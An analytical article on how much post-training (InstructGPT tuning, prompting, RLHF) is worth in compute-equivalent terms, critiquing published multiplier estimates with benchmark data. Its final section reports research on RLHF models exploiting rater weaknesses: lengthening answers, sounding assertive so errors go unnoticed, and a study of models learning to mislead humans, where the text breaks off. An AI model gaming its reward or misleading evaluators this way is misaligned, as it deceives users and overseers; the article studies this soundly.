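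Sampling error can't plausibly explain the whole spread, however. Tuning lowered the small model's score by more than 6 points on SQuADv2, which has nearly 12,000 questions, and raised it by 22 points on SST, which has 872. The SST gain is real, but it probably has little to do with recognizing sentiment. The two smaller GPT-3 models scored around 60% on SST, where guessing gives about 50%, and they did far better when the prompt included solved examples.

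### The two results above 135

Davidson and colleagues list a CEG of more than 130 for InstructGPT on TruthfulQA, summaries of news articles, and summaries of Reddit posts. On all three, the smallest InstructGPT beat the largest GPT-3. But the base models hardly improve with size on these tests. From 1.3 billion to 175 billion parameters, GPT-3 gained 5.8 points on TruthfulQA and 1.4 points on summarization, compared with 23.2 points on HellaSwag.

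On a line that flat, small differences turn into huge multipliers. InstructGPT's summaries scored 3.2 points above those of GPT-3 at the same size. Extending the line through the smallest and largest GPT-3 models gives

CEG = 135^(3.2/1.4) ≈ 74,000

On HellaSwag, a gain of 3.2 points would have been equivalent to using about 1.5 times the compute. The summary score measures word overlap with a reference summary, so its points are not equivalent to accuracy points. Still, it would be unreasonable to conclude from these numbers that the small model summarizes as well as a GPT-3 with 74,000 times the compute. The estimate "above 135" is more cautious, but it depends on the same flat line.

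The summarization results also count as one benchmark at most. The table lists identical scores, to three decimal places, for all twelve models on two different test sets, one of 2,354 news articles and the other of 2,500 Reddit posts. Someone almost certainly copied one row over the other, and it is unclear which test set the surviving scores describe. Davidson and colleagues relied on the published table and counted the two rows as separate benchmarks.

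TruthfulQA is odd in a different way. Its 817 questions invite popular misconceptions, and its makers chose some of them because GPT-3 got them wrong, which may help explain why a larger GPT-3 does little better. The score in the table counts answers that are both true and informative. If an answer only has to be true, the results are as follows:

| Model | True answers |
|---|---|
| GPT-3, 1.3B | 31.2% |
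| GPT-3, 6B | 22.0% |
| GPT-3, 175B | 28.4% |
| InstructGPT, 1.3B | 29.7% |

Tuning slightly lowered the small model's score, but the tuned model still beats the largest GPT-3. The lower-bound method therefore gives a CEG of more than 135 for a change that made the model worse. Davidson and colleagues' written procedure would allow this, because it compares the tuned model with a larger base model and not with the base model it was tuned from.

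Human evaluation supports the same conclusion. Ouyang and colleagues reported that tuning made their models more truthful on TruthfulQA, except for the 1.3-billion-parameter InstructGPT, which was slightly less truthful than GPT-3 at the same size. The small InstructGPT still scored higher for answers that were both true and informative, apparently because it gave definite answers more often. About 12% of the small GPT-3's answers were true but uninformative, while almost none of InstructGPT's were.

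A third way of asking the questions, which added an instruction to answer only when certain, produced two conflicting CEGs. The small InstructGPT gave true and informative answers 24.2% of the time, while GPT-3 scored 21.8%, 26.7% and 24.2% at its three sizes, from smallest to largest. InstructGPT matches the largest GPT-3, which suggests a CEG of 135, but its score also lies between those of the two smaller models, which suggests a CEG of about 2. Both readings are correct because GPT-3's score rises and then falls with size, passing through 24.2% twice.

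### More compute or less

The two definitions of the CEG can give very different values for the larger models in the same table. On SST, the tuned models scored 81.2%, 90.1% and 90.0% at the three sizes. The largest model, with 175 billion parameters, scored 89.8% before tuning. By the definition that Davidson and colleagues use, its 0.2-point gain means tuning was worth about 1.02 times the compute. The other definition uses the smallest tuned model that could match the base model's 89.8%. On the tuned curve, that model would have about 5.7 billion parameters, so tuning was worth a factor of 31.

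The first figure matters to a developer who has already trained the large model, because tuning barely helps that model with this task. The second matters to someone deciding what to train, because tuning makes most of the large model's pretraining unnecessary for this task. Both figures are correct, but applying one to the other situation would put a forecast off by a factor of 30.

The two definitions also give different multipliers on HellaSwag, where the base curve is steep and the sample is large, but the gap is smaller. At 6 billion parameters, tuning was worth 1.7 times the compute by the first definition and 1.2 times by the second.

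The table also includes models with supervised tuning alone, and their results count against treating RLHF as a separate factor. On SST, the small supervised model scored 87.3%, for a CEG of about 100. The small InstructGPT, which also had RLHF, scored lower, so the factor for RLHF on this test is below 1. Davidson and colleagues' figure of 3,900 for following instructions includes a factor of more than 130 for RLHF, based on raters' preferences.

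### The alignment tax

The three tests with multipliers below 1 are examples of an alignment tax, a loss of benchmark performance caused by training a model to behave as people want. Ouyang and colleagues wanted to avoid it because it gives users a reason to choose a model that is more capable and less aligned. The tax was much larger in their first version of RLHF, which used only customers' prompts. These are the zero-shot scores at 175 billion parameters:

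| Test | GPT-3 | RLHF alone | RLHF with pretraining text |
|---|---|---|---|
| HellaSwag | 78.1 | 74.3 | 80.7 |
| SQuADv2 | 64.3 | 43.7 | 59.9 |
| French-to-English translation | 38.9 | 24.2 | 34.3 |
| DROP | 27.5 | 13.1 | 15.2 |

With RLHF alone, the largest model scored below the smallest GPT-3 on SQuADv2, translation and DROP. The reasoning that gives a CEG above 135 for TruthfulQA would put its CEG on these three tests below 1/135, but few people would conclude that RLHF had destroyed 99% of the value of pretraining. Part of the loss is more likely due to the scoring, which compares the wording of an answer with a short reference answer. A model that has learned to reply in full, helpful sentences would lose points even when it is right. If so, the test is measuring the form of the answer, and the very small multipliers are as misleading as the very large ones for a similar reason.

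The remedy was to keep some pretraining going during RLHF. OpenAI added a term to the quantity that training maximizes:

γ × (average log-probability of pretraining text under the model)

The training objective then also includes how well the model still predicts ordinary text, weighted by γ. On the 1.3-billion-parameter model, a γ of 20 or more reversed the score drops on the tests the researchers checked, and they used 27.8 for every model size. They also tried the simpler remedy of increasing the penalty for drifting away from the original model. Even at 100 times its usual strength, the penalty did not restore the scores, and it sharply reduced the reward.

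The pretraining text raised the HellaSwag score above GPT-3's. It increased the largest model's CEG from below 1/135 to about 1/14 on SQuADv2, and to about 1/37 on translation. The zero-shot DROP score hardly changed, though the model recovered most of the loss when the prompt included solved examples.

Raters liked the versions with and without pretraining text about equally, so two models that would get nearly the same multiplier from win rates differ by a factor of more than 9 on SQuADv2. How much the remedy hurt performance also depended on the test. At 1.3 billion parameters, RLHF alone had raised the share of true and informative answers on TruthfulQA from 19.3% to 52.4%, and adding the pretraining text lowered it to 28.5%.

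Even the direction of the effect can depend on when training stops. When the researchers trained the small model for twice as long as usual, its scores on DROP and SQuADv2 started above GPT-3's and ended slightly below them.

A newer version of the alignment tax appears when a model gets many attempts at a problem. *Sharpening Tax in Post-Training* (2026) compares the scores of base models and versions with further training, including reinforcement learning, at the same number of attempts. Among the largest models studied, the base model scored higher at almost every number of attempts and on almost every benchmark. The paper concludes that current training methods make single answers better and more consistent but reduce the range of problems a model can solve by trying repeatedly. The CEG of such training could therefore be above 1 for a user who asks once and below 1 for one who can check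 hundreds of attempts.

### What raters made of FLAN and T0

Raters liked InstructGPT's outputs, but the model gained little on most benchmarks. If one multiplier covered both rater preference and benchmark scores, tuning that does well on benchmarks should also please raters. This can be tested with the copies of GPT-3 that OpenAI tuned on FLAN and T0 data, because both collections had produced large benchmark gains in their original models.

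The raters hired by Ouyang and colleagues preferred InstructGPT to the two copies of GPT-3 fine-tuned on academic examples 78% and 79% of the time. They also scored each model's answers from 1 to 7. The two copies scored above plain GPT-3, slightly below the model with supervised tuning on OpenAI's own demonstrations, and about level with GPT-3 given a good few-shot prompt. Two of the researchers had competed to find that prompt, each spending an hour trying out prompts on GPT-3. On these requests, fine-tuning on a million academic examples raised GPT-3's scores about as much as an hour or two of prompt writing.

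For each copy, OpenAI kept the version from the training run that its reward model scored highest, which should have helped the copies with the raters. But the prompts favoured InstructGPT, since they came from customers using its earlier versions. OpenAI also did not publish benchmark scores for the two copies, so the benchmark gains from FLAN and T0 data were measured on other base models. The comparison therefore does not give two multipliers for the same model.

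The ranking of tuning methods depends on the measurement. Raters' scores put the CEG of FLAN and T0 tuning at about 1 relative to prompted GPT-3. But on held-out benchmarks, T0 beat GPT-3 with about a ninth of the compute, and tuning on related data gave the 8-billion-parameter PaLM a CEG of about 5 on exam questions. The pattern was reversed for OpenAI's data, which had a CEG of at least 130 based on raters' scores but close to 1 on HellaSwag.

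### Rough estimates in aggregate

Davidson and colleagues anticipated much of this criticism. They say they lack confidence in any individual estimate, and that researchers can identify the worst cases, such as tests with a flat base curve, and correct or drop them. They argue that many uncertain estimates can still be informative together. Most of the techniques they studied had a CEG above 5, and some had one above 20. They conclude that cheap improvements after pretraining can match a ten- to hundredfold increase in pretraining compute.

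Several of the errors in these estimates push upward, so averaging would not cancel them as it would random errors. Davidson and colleagues point out that authors tend to report tests where their method does well, and to include a larger base model for comparison when their method beats it. Their own rule of generally keeping the highest ratio for each benchmark raises the estimates further. When they re-estimated the value of written-out reasoning with a different family of models and mostly less mathematical tests, seven of the eight figures were between 1.2 and 2, whereas their original estimate was above 9 on many benchmarks.

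The ten tests of InstructGPT allow a similar check because Ouyang and colleagues reported losses as well as gains. For the small model, the highest multiplier is above 135, but the median is about 1.6. For the 175-billion-parameter model, the median is just under 1. An aggregate built from the best result for each technique would not reflect these medians.

The defence is stronger when limited to the tasks each technique is meant for. Minerva's developers wanted better mathematics and OpenAI wanted better replies to customers, and both achieved with a little extra training what would otherwise have taken far more pretraining. That is useful to know even if the factor could be 10 or 100, because a regulator, for instance, learns that a small amount of training can greatly change what a model does in a chosen area. For InstructGPT, Davidson and colleagues list three results: a very large gain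 at following instructions, a gain of more than 130 on a few benchmarks, and no gain on many others. The second is doubtful, for the reasons above, but a forecaster would do better to keep the other two separate than to average them.

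## How much of the gain remains when the base model gets help with the task

The small InstructGPT's compute-equivalent gain (CEG) of about 48 on SST, the film-review sentiment test, came from a zero-shot comparison. GPT-3 may have done badly because it had learned too little in pretraining or because the bare prompt did not make the task clear. Extra pretraining compute is an inefficient way to make up for an unclear prompt. To find out how much of the gain comes from unclear prompts, researchers have given base models better prompts and, more recently, a short round of training on the task itself.

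### GPT-3 with a good prompt

Raters preferred the 175-billion-parameter InstructGPT to plain GPT-3 of the same size 85% of the time, and to GPT-3 with a few-shot prompt 71% of the time. Percentages are a poor scale for comparing these leads, because a point means more near 100% than near 50%. Log-odds, the natural logarithm of p / (1 − p), avoid this problem:

log(0.85 / 0.15) ≈ 1.73

log(0.71 / 0.29) ≈ 0.90

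On the log-odds scale, 0 means that raters like both models equally. In the formula that connects a reward model to raters' choices, the log-odds that raters prefer one answer to another equal the difference in reward between the two. The prompt removed 0.84 of InstructGPT's original advantage of 1.73, or about half. Ouyang and colleagues give margins of error of 3 and 4 points for the two win rates, so the share that remains could be from about 40% to 65%.

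The search for a prompt was serious but small. Two researchers each spent an hour on it and submitted their two best versions, and the one of the four with the highest reward model score was used. GPT-3 then received that same text before every request, whether the customer wanted a story or a classification. A different prompt for each kind of request might have reduced the lead further.

The small InstructGPT also did better than the largest GPT-3 with this prompt, so the lower bound of 130 on the CEG still holds. Half the advantage can disappear without changing the bound because the bound depends only on which model came out ahead, and a larger GPT-3 did little better than a small one on this measure. Davidson and colleagues put the prompt's own CEG above 130 as well, so two hours of prompt writing and no training give the same lower bound as InstructGPT's tuning.

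Prompts help less on most benchmarks. On SuperGLUE, a set of language-understanding tests, a 6.7-billion-parameter GPT-3 model given a few solved examples beat the 175-billion-parameter model without them, which Davidson and colleagues count as a compute-equivalent gain (CEG) above 26. On two other tests, one about everyday physics and one about conversations, the smaller model with examples beat only the next size up, for a CEG of about 2.

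### Benchmarks with solved examples

Ouyang and colleagues ran eight of their benchmarks a second time with solved examples in the prompt, for the tuned models as well as for GPT-3. Most prompts had 15 examples. Those for DROP and SQuADv2 had four extra passages with questions, and those for QuAC had two. Interpolating the small InstructGPT's few-shot scores on GPT-3's few-shot curve gives these multipliers, next to the zero-shot ones:

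| Test | GPT-3, 1.3B | GPT-3, 6B | GPT-3, 175B | InstructGPT, 1.3B | CEG, few-shot | CEG, zero-shot |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST (film comments) | 84.2 | 93.0 | 94.4 | 83.8 | below 1 | 48 |
| WSC (pronouns) | 58.7 | 65.4 | 79.8 | 64.4 | 3.7 | 29 |
| QuAC (a series of questions) | 36.0 | 41.8 | 45.4 | 39.4 | 2.5 | 2.1 |
| RTE (inference) | 58.5 | 68.2 | 61.4 | 54.5 | below 1 | 1.2 |
| HellaSwag (completion) | 55.0 | 67.7 | 79.1 | 55.9 | 1.1 | 1.04 |
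| SQuADv2 (questions on a passage) | 58.9 | 62.3 | 69.8 | 58.3 | below 1 | below 1 |
| DROP (counting and sums) | 25.4 | 30.1 | 35.3 | 23.9 | below 1 | below 1 |
| French-to-English translation | 31.4 | 35.5 | 39.9 | 27.7 | below 1 | below 1 |

When the base model gets help, the largest multiplier falls from 48 to under 4. That remaining gain is on WSC, where InstructGPT beats GPT-3 of the same size by only six questions out of 104. On SST, 15 examples raised the small GPT-3 from 59.2% to 84.2%, slightly above the tuned model. The difference is only three or four comments out of 872, so a multiplier below 1 here means no measurable gain. The two larger InstructGPT models also scored within a point of GPT-3 at the same size.

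The version with only supervised tuning kept a small lead on SST. It scored 90.9% with examples, and its CEG fell from about 100 zero-shot to about 3.

QuAC hardly changed, probably because even the "zero-shot" GPT-3 had often seen what an answer should look like. Each item is a conversation about a passage, and the prompt includes the earlier questions and their answers. If this explanation is right, the multiplier of about 2 is closer to what tuning added beyond the answer format. That multiplier is modest, but it is unlikely to be noise because the test has over 7,000 questions.

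Few-shot examples also shrank the losses from tuning. On SQuADv2, the small InstructGPT trailed GPT-3 by 6.5 points zero-shot but only half a point few-shot. On DROP, the gap halved from 3.0 points to 1.5. Answer format therefore accounted for much of the alignment tax on these two tests, as it did for most of the gain on SST. On translation, however, the tuned model still trailed by 3.7 points with 15 examples.

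### A fixed prompt in place of tuning

Prompting GPT-3 halved raters' preference for InstructGPT. In *The Unlocking Spell on Base LLMs*, Lin, Ravichander and colleagues (2023) tried to remove the need for tuning. Like the LIMA researchers, who tuned a model on only 1,000 examples, they suspected that tuning mostly teaches a style.

The researchers first measured how often a tuned model's word choices differ from its base model's. They had a tuned Llama 2 model with 7 billion parameters answer 1,000 prompts, then checked how the base model ranked each token of the answers, given the prompt and the answer so far. The base model ranked the same token first 77.7% of the time and among its top three 92.2% of the time. Where the models' choices differed, the tuned model had often chosen a stylistic or cautionary word, such as "However" or "cannot". Words that carried facts mostly matched.

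This is good evidence that the facts were already in the base model, but it overstates how similar the two models are in use. The base model was continuing text that the tuned model had begun, which is a large hint. Even if only 7.8% of tokens fall outside the base model's top three, a 300-token answer has about 23 places where the base model would probably have produced a different token.

The researchers then wrote a prompt, called URIAL, to supply the style. It has general instructions for an assistant and three example questions with answers, 1,011 tokens in all, and it stays the same for every request. Each answer opens in a friendly way, sets out its points in detail and ends with a summary. GPT-4 graded the models' replies to 800 ordinary requests for five qualities, including helpfulness and factual accuracy, and ChatGPT graded replies to 200 harmful requests for safety. The average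 scores, out of 5, were as follows:

| Base model | No examples | URIAL prompt | Developer's tuned version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2, 7 billion | 2.90 | 4.33 | 4.47 |
| Llama 2, 70 billion | 3.33 | 4.74 | 4.67 |
| Mistral, 7 billion | not reported | 4.63 | 4.44 |

On the smaller Llama 2 the prompt achieved about 90% of what tuning did, and on the other two models it did better than tuning. The effect on the multiplier is large. Without examples, the tuned 7-billion-parameter model beats a base model ten times its size, so tuning is worth more than a factor of 10 (taking size as a stand-in for compute). When both base models have the URIAL prompt, the tuned model falls between them:

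(4.47 − 4.33) / (4.74 − 4.33) = 0.34

CEG = 10^0.34 ≈ 2.2

Leaving out the safety grades lowers this to about 1.1. These numbers are rough because the scores cluster near the top of the scale and the 70-billion-parameter models ran in a compressed form. Still, in this evaluation, giving the small model a thousand tokens of text improved it nearly as much as tuning did.

However, URIAL's prompt itself relied on tuned models. Lin and colleagues modelled its example answers on those of ChatGPT and similar assistants, whose tendency to write lists they attribute to human feedback in training. The general instructions came from the tuned Llama 2. Ordinary question-and-answer examples without this restyling raised the 7-billion-parameter model's score only from 2.90 to 3.18. Someone writing a prompt before ChatGPT existed would have known much less about what graders like, so part of URIAL's success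 comes from other people's work on RLHF.

### Follow-up questions and newer models

Zhao, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2024), in *Is In-Context Learning Sufficient for Instruction Following in LLMs?*, tested URIAL on MT-Bench, a standard set of requests that each come with a follow-up. GPT-4 again did the grading. In nine pairs of models, the tuned version had the higher average every time. The table shows five of the pairs:

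| Model | First answer: base with URIAL | First answer: tuned | Follow-up: base with URIAL | Follow-up: tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B, v0.1 | 7.49 | 7.31 | 5.86 | 6.39 |
| Llama 2, 70B | 7.61 | 7.37 | 6.61 | 7.03 |
| Llama 3, 8B | 6.84 | 8.29 | 4.65 | 7.42 |
| Llama 3, 70B | 7.71 | 8.96 | 5.09 | 8.51 |
| GPT-4 | 7.96 | 8.96 | 5.04 | 9.03 |

Prompted base models gave better first answers than their tuned versions in only two pairs, Mistral v0.1 and the larger Llama 2. Lin's group had used both of those base models, so their favourable result does not seem to carry over to most others. With Llama 3, the tuned 8-billion-parameter model beat the prompted 70-billion-parameter base model even on first answers, so tuning was worth more than a nearly ninefold increase in size.

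The reason seems to be that tuning improved and the prompt did not. Between Llama 2 and Llama 3, the score on first answers rose by 0.1 points for the prompted 70-billion-parameter base model and by 1.6 for the tuned version. Comparing a prompt containing three examples with a company's full tuning effort is also rather lopsided, and Zhao and colleagues looked for ways to strengthen the prompt.

Adding good examples to the prompt raised scores on first answers until there were 10 to 30 of them, and then scores levelled off. Searching for the best examples to add worked better. With three examples chosen from 100 candidates, the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 rose from 6.95 to 7.81 on MT-Bench, compared with 8.27 for the tuned version. But the search picked the examples that produced the highest MT-Bench scores, and the improvement on a second test was small.

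The follow-ups are weak because URIAL's examples each contain a single exchange. Rewriting the examples as two-exchange conversations raised Llama 3.1's follow-up score from 5.31 to 6.44. Keeping the original examples and adding a separately labelled group of three two-exchange examples raised it to 6.71, which closes a little over half the gap to the tuned version's 7.73.

Some of the gain attributed to prompts came from the settings used to generate text. A language model picks each token at random from its predicted probabilities, and a setting called temperature controls how often it picks an unlikely one. Lin's group penalized repetition and set the temperature to zero, which makes the model always pick the most probable token. With those settings and no examples, a Mistral base model scored 6.61 on first answers, compared with 7.00 with URIAL. Its tuned version did well at almost any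 setting, while the base model depended on good ones. Ouyang and colleagues had noticed the same weakness in GPT-3, and they used a lower temperature for GPT-3 than for InstructGPT in their paper's sample answers. A fair baseline therefore gives the base model good settings as well as a good prompt.

Zhao and colleagues also compared prompting and tuning using the same examples for both. For Mistral, the two methods gave about equally good first answers with up to 50 examples. For Llama 3.1, 20 to 30 examples in the prompt worked as well as tuning on 2,000 or more. However, tuning kept improving with more data, and it was better for follow-ups at every data size, even though none of the training examples included one. Tuning on single exchanges therefore also helped the models with conversations, while putting the same examples in a prompt made them worse at conversations than giving them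 no examples.

### Agent tasks

Lin's group warned that a prompt might not be enough for coding, mathematics or agents (models that carry out a task through a series of actions). In 2024 METR, an organisation that tests AI systems for dangerous capabilities, published results for agents based on GPT-4. OpenAI had given METR access to the base model, which few outsiders have been able to use.

The test had 195 tasks, such as repairing a faulty server, building a small website, answering hard science questions with web access and making rough numerical estimates. A simple program let the model run commands on a computer, read the results and decide what to do next. METR added a demonstration of an agent at work to the base model's prompt, and the base model succeeded on 5% of tasks (±2 points). The first tuned version did better, and the June 2023 version reached 30% (±6 points) in the same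 program.

METR compares this gain to the improvement from GPT-3.5 Turbo to GPT-4, measured with METR's most elaborate agent program. Davidson and colleagues estimate that GPT-4 took about ten times as much training compute as GPT-3.5. Tuning would then be worth very roughly a factor of 10 in compute on these tasks, even though the base model had help. This isn't a proper compute-equivalent gain, because GPT-3.5 Turbo was itself a tuned model and OpenAI has not published the training compute for either model.

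METR's staff spent only "a day or two" on the base model's prompt and thought more work would probably have improved its score. The choice of tasks may also have widened the gap, because for some groups of tasks METR had first checked that an agent based on a newer tuned model could solve at least one. But METR also put considerable effort into the tuned model, adding better tools and a reward model to choose among possible actions, and its success rate rose only from 30% to 38%, which could be chance. This suggests that tuning had already captured most of the easy gains.

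Long tasks are harder for a base model than single questions because each step is another chance to make a formatting mistake. For example, a hypothetical model that formats each command correctly 95% of the time would get through 20 commands without a mistake only 36% of the time (0.95^20 ≈ 0.36). Tuning that raised the rate per command to 99.5% would bring this to about 90%. A large gain on agent tasks could therefore come from more reliable behaviour, without much new knowledge. METR's experiment can't separate the effects of reliability and knowledge, but it shows that a demonstration in the prompt was a poor substitute for OpenAI's tuning.

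### Training both models on the test task

A prompt can familiarize a model with a task only to a limited extent. Even with five solved examples in its prompt, the 8-billion-parameter PaLM scored no better than guessing on the MMLU exam questions, but tuning it on other tasks doubled its score. It is hard to tell from this result whether tuning taught the model something or only got it used to exam questions.

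Developers know which benchmarks people care about and increasingly prepare their models for those types of question, for instance by including similar material or instruction data in training. Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt (2024) call this "training on the test task" in *Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence*. It differs from cheating, where a model is trained on the actual test questions, and they do not consider it malpractice. But it makes comparisons unfair when some models have had more of this training than others.

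To make comparisons fairer, Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues train every model on the same benchmark-relevant material before testing it. On MMLU, newer models had seemed to make better use of their pretraining compute than older ones. After the adjustment, the researchers found that old and new models followed the same curve relating accuracy to pretraining compute. Accuracy also began to rise at much smaller model sizes, and abilities that had seemed to emerge suddenly in large models largely stopped looking sudden.

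CEG multipliers become large and unreliable when small base models score at chance and the curve is flat. If a little practice raises those models above chance, the curve was flat partly because they were unfamiliar with the task. In that case, the CEG of 5.3 on MMLU for tuning the 8-billion-parameter PaLM probably owes a good deal to practice with exam questions. Finding out how much would require giving the base model the same practice.

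Wang and Heckel (2026), in *Test-time RL alignment exposes task familiarity artifacts in LLM benchmarks*, describe a follow-up study that extended the method to more benchmarks and found that it made model rankings more consistent across them. They also point out that the result depends on the practice material, which is a weakness of the method. The official training questions for MMLU, for example, are mostly reading comprehension, although the test is about knowledge. When they trained one small mathematics model separately on 1,000 examples from each of four collections, its accuracy on a set of competition problems varied by more than 16 points.

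Their alternative needs only one solved problem. It has two stages:

1. The model practises on a single problem with a known answer, using reinforcement learning, until it has picked up the format.
2. The model then attempts the benchmark's own questions many times each, without seeing the answers. Whichever answer it gives most often counts as correct, and training rewards the attempts that agree with it.

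The second stage works because a model's most common answer can be right more often than a single attempt. Suppose the model answers a problem correctly in 40% of attempts and spreads the other 60% over many wrong answers. The correct answer is then the most common one, and rewarding the model for agreeing with it can push the 40% towards 100% without anyone supplying the solution. If the most common answer is wrong, the same training reinforces the mistake.

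Wang and Heckel applied this to Qwen2.5-Math, a base model that Alibaba had pretrained heavily on mathematics, and to versions of it that various groups had tuned for reasoning. In the published results, the tuned versions of the 7-billion-parameter model led the base model by 27 points on average. After every model went through the two stages, the lead almost vanished, and the base model beat several of the tuned ones. They found a similar pattern in smaller Qwen models and in Llama models.

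One exception was DeepSeek-R1-Distill, which had learned from the written reasoning of a much stronger model and kept a consistent lead even after the base model got practice. Tuning that brings in material from a better model can therefore teach more than familiarity with the task, even if familiarity accounted for a large part of the other tuned models' gain.

Because the second stage uses the test questions, the models might have adapted to those particular problems. To check, Wang and Heckel trained on half the problems and tested on the other half. Accuracy on the two halves was nearly the same.

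A more serious objection is that this "base model" is no longer a base model, because it has gone through reinforcement learning on mathematics problems, the same method developers used to make several of the tuned versions. The result shows that a simple recipe with almost no labelled data can match many elaborate ones, but not that tuning adds nothing, since the base model needed tuning to catch up. The 27-point lead may also be inflated, because it combines scores from different papers, and groups that report a new method have little reason to look for the base model's best settings.

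For claims about reasoning ability, though, the comparison seems right, because a model that can reach the same accuracy by practising on its own guesses already had what it needed after pretraining. The same applies outside mathematics. Wang and Heckel report that models that had scored poorly on a test of clinical diagnosis reached about the accuracy of human doctors after the same procedure.

### Whether needing help should count against a model

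One argument for the large multipliers is that people want a model that works without help. Most users type a short request and do not know which examples or settings would improve the reply. For them, GPT-3's zero-shot performance is its real performance, and the multiplier of 48 fairly describes how much tuning helped with sorting film comments.

This is a good argument against a baseline that depends on the user's skill. It is weaker against a prompt like URIAL, because the company that runs the model can add the same text to every request without the user ever seeing it. What the company then saves by tuning is mainly the cost of processing that text. GPT-3 needs about two operations per parameter for each token it reads, so a 1,011-token prompt costs

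2 × 175 billion × 1,011 ≈ 3.5 × 10¹⁴ FLOP

per request. Tuning the largest InstructGPT took about 5.6 × 10²¹ FLOP, which is equivalent to adding the prompt to some 16 million requests. A popular service would pass that number quickly, although Lin and colleagues note that it can store most of the work on a fixed prompt and reuse it. Either way, the saving is tiny next to the cost of pretraining a model 48 times larger.

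The defence is much stronger for conversations and agent tasks, where adding text to the prompt did not close the gap. A company also could not replace a general assistant with a base model that needs a separate round of reinforcement learning for every kind of question. In those cases tuning gives users something they cannot easily get another way, and METR's rough factor of 10 is a better guide to its value than the multipliers near 1 on short benchmark questions.

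Where prompting works, the large zero-shot multipliers are misleading in forecasts. The CEG on SST is 48, but a developer without tuning would in practice have put 15 labelled film comments in the prompt instead of training a model with 48 times the compute.

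## What human raters reward

A good prompt removed only about half of raters' preference for InstructGPT over GPT-3. The rest could come from answers that are better or that only look better. If they only look better, a high win rate can produce a large CEG for a model that knows no more than its base model. To distinguish the two, researchers have compared raters' judgements with known answers, careful fact-checking and program tests.

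### Imitations of ChatGPT

In early 2023, several groups tuned small open models on ChatGPT's answers and reported that the results came close to ChatGPT itself. Gudibande, Wallace and colleagues (2023) tested this claim in *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs*. They tuned the base models GPT-2 (1.5 billion parameters) and LLaMA (7 billion and 13 billion) on up to 150 million tokens of ChatGPT conversations, mostly from public websites. Then 71 crowdworkers compared the models' answers with ChatGPT's on 255 new prompts, without knowing which model wrote which. Three workers judged each pair, and the majority decided.

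The raters judged about 70% of the best imitation model's answers to be as good as ChatGPT's or better. That figure counts ties as successes, so it is more flattering than a win rate, but the researchers still found it surprisingly high. They then ran benchmarks. On Natural Questions, a set of factual questions with answers in Wikipedia, ChatGPT got 31% right and the LLaMA models scored as follows:

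| Tuning data | 7 billion | 13 billion |
|---|---|---|
| None (base model) | 17% | 20% |
| ChatGPT conversations | 10% | 15% |
| Questions resembling the test | 22% | 27% |

After tuning on conversations, the larger model scored below the smaller base model on this test. Using model size as a proxy for compute, the tuning's CEG here is therefore less than 7/13, or about 0.54. The tuned models also did not improve on MMLU's exam questions or on a coding test.

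The last row shows that tuning could raise the score when the data matched the test. Tuning on 6,000 questions and answers that ChatGPT had written in the style of Natural Questions took the 7-billion-parameter model past the larger base model, for a CEG above 13/7, or about 1.86. Some of that gain may come from practice with the format. The paper describes the test as three-shot in one place and zero-shot in another, so it is unclear whether the base models were shown examples.

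The imitation models had mainly learned ChatGPT's style. When ChatGPT answered with a list, base LLaMA also used a list 13% of the time, the most heavily tuned model 81% of the time, and a second answer from ChatGPT 83% of the time. The share of answers that GPT-4 judged authoritative in tone rose from 57% to 98%. In one example, the imitation model compared two reinforcement learning methods in ChatGPT's format, with an opening paragraph, a list of differences and a summary, but it got the differences wrong.

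The raters did respond somewhat to ability. Their ratings rose with the size of the base model, while adding conversations to the tuning data soon made no difference. Gudibande and colleagues concluded that building better base models was the best way to improve open models, nearly the opposite of what Ouyang and colleagues concluded from InstructGPT. The two results are compatible if the first round of tuning helps a lot by getting the model to answer at all, and further tuning of the same kind adds little.

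### Length and confidence

Longer answers tend to win comparisons. In the early work on summaries, length explained about a third of the lead that human feedback gave the larger model. *A Long Way to Go* (Singhal, Xu and colleagues, 2023) found a much larger effect in three other settings. The researchers applied RLHF to 7-billion-parameter LLaMA models that had already had supervised tuning, using human preferences in one setting, Stack Exchange votes in another and machine-made preferences in the third. To isolate the effect of length, they grouped answers into 20-token length ranges and measured how much the reward rose within each range.

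| Setting | Average length, before → after RLHF | Share of reward gain not due to length | Win rate over starting model, usual reward | Win rate, length-only reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| General questions (human preferences) | 100 → 230 tokens | 2% | 58% | 56% |
| Technical questions (votes) | 203 → 257 | 53% | 58% | 59% |
| Conversations (machine-made) | 59 → 94 | 27% | 63% | 64% |

For the last column, the researchers replaced the reward model with a formula that depends only on length:

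reward = 1 − |length / L − 1|

where L is a target length, set at 156 tokens for the general questions. An answer of 156 tokens earns 1, and one of 78 tokens earns 0.5, whatever it says. Training on this formula did about as well as training on a model of people's preferences.

The judges here were language models imitating human raters. They may have favoured length themselves, but that can't fully explain the results. On the general questions, the model trained on the length formula averaged only 118 tokens and won 56% of comparisons, while the longest of eight answers from the starting model averaged 141 tokens and won 48%. Singhal and colleagues suspect that the penalty for drifting from the starting model discouraged padding, so the model had to lengthen its answers by describing things more fully. Some of what looks like a bias towards length may therefore be a reasonable preference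 for detail.

The reward model for general questions had apparently learned little except that people liked longer answers. It predicted people's choices 61.5% of the time, and its scores correlated strongly with length (0.72). After the researchers balanced the training data so that longer answers no longer won more often, accuracy fell to 52.6%, barely better than guessing.

Confidence has a similar effect, and it is more worrying because it can hide mistakes. Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023), in *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, had several tuned models answer the same requests in different tones. A hidden instruction told the model to respond authoritatively, as an expert would, or cautiously, as if unfamiliar with the topic. Separate groups of crowdworkers rated the answers' overall quality, marked their errors, and rated their assertiveness. The researchers also checked 300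 examples for each type of error themselves.

Crowdworkers missed some factual errors, especially in assertive answers. They marked more factual errors in cautious answers than in ordinary ones, while the researchers found fewer, perhaps because cautious answers were shorter and made fewer claims. Assertiveness correlated with rated quality at 0.68. That correlation alone doesn't prove a bias, since better answers may sound more assured, but the missed errors suggest one.

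Hosking and colleagues also found that Llama 2, which Meta trained with RLHF, sounded more assertive than other models with the same quality ratings. They call this preliminary evidence, since the models differed in many other ways.

### Approval without correctness

Raters' weaknesses matter more when a model trains on their judgements, because the model can learn to exploit whatever they fail to notice. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) tested this in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, using two tasks with known answers. In one, a 7-billion-parameter model read a passage of about 5,000 tokens, chose between two answers to a question and argued for its choice. In the other, a model of the same size solved difficult programming problems by writing programs that had to pass an average of 34 tests each.

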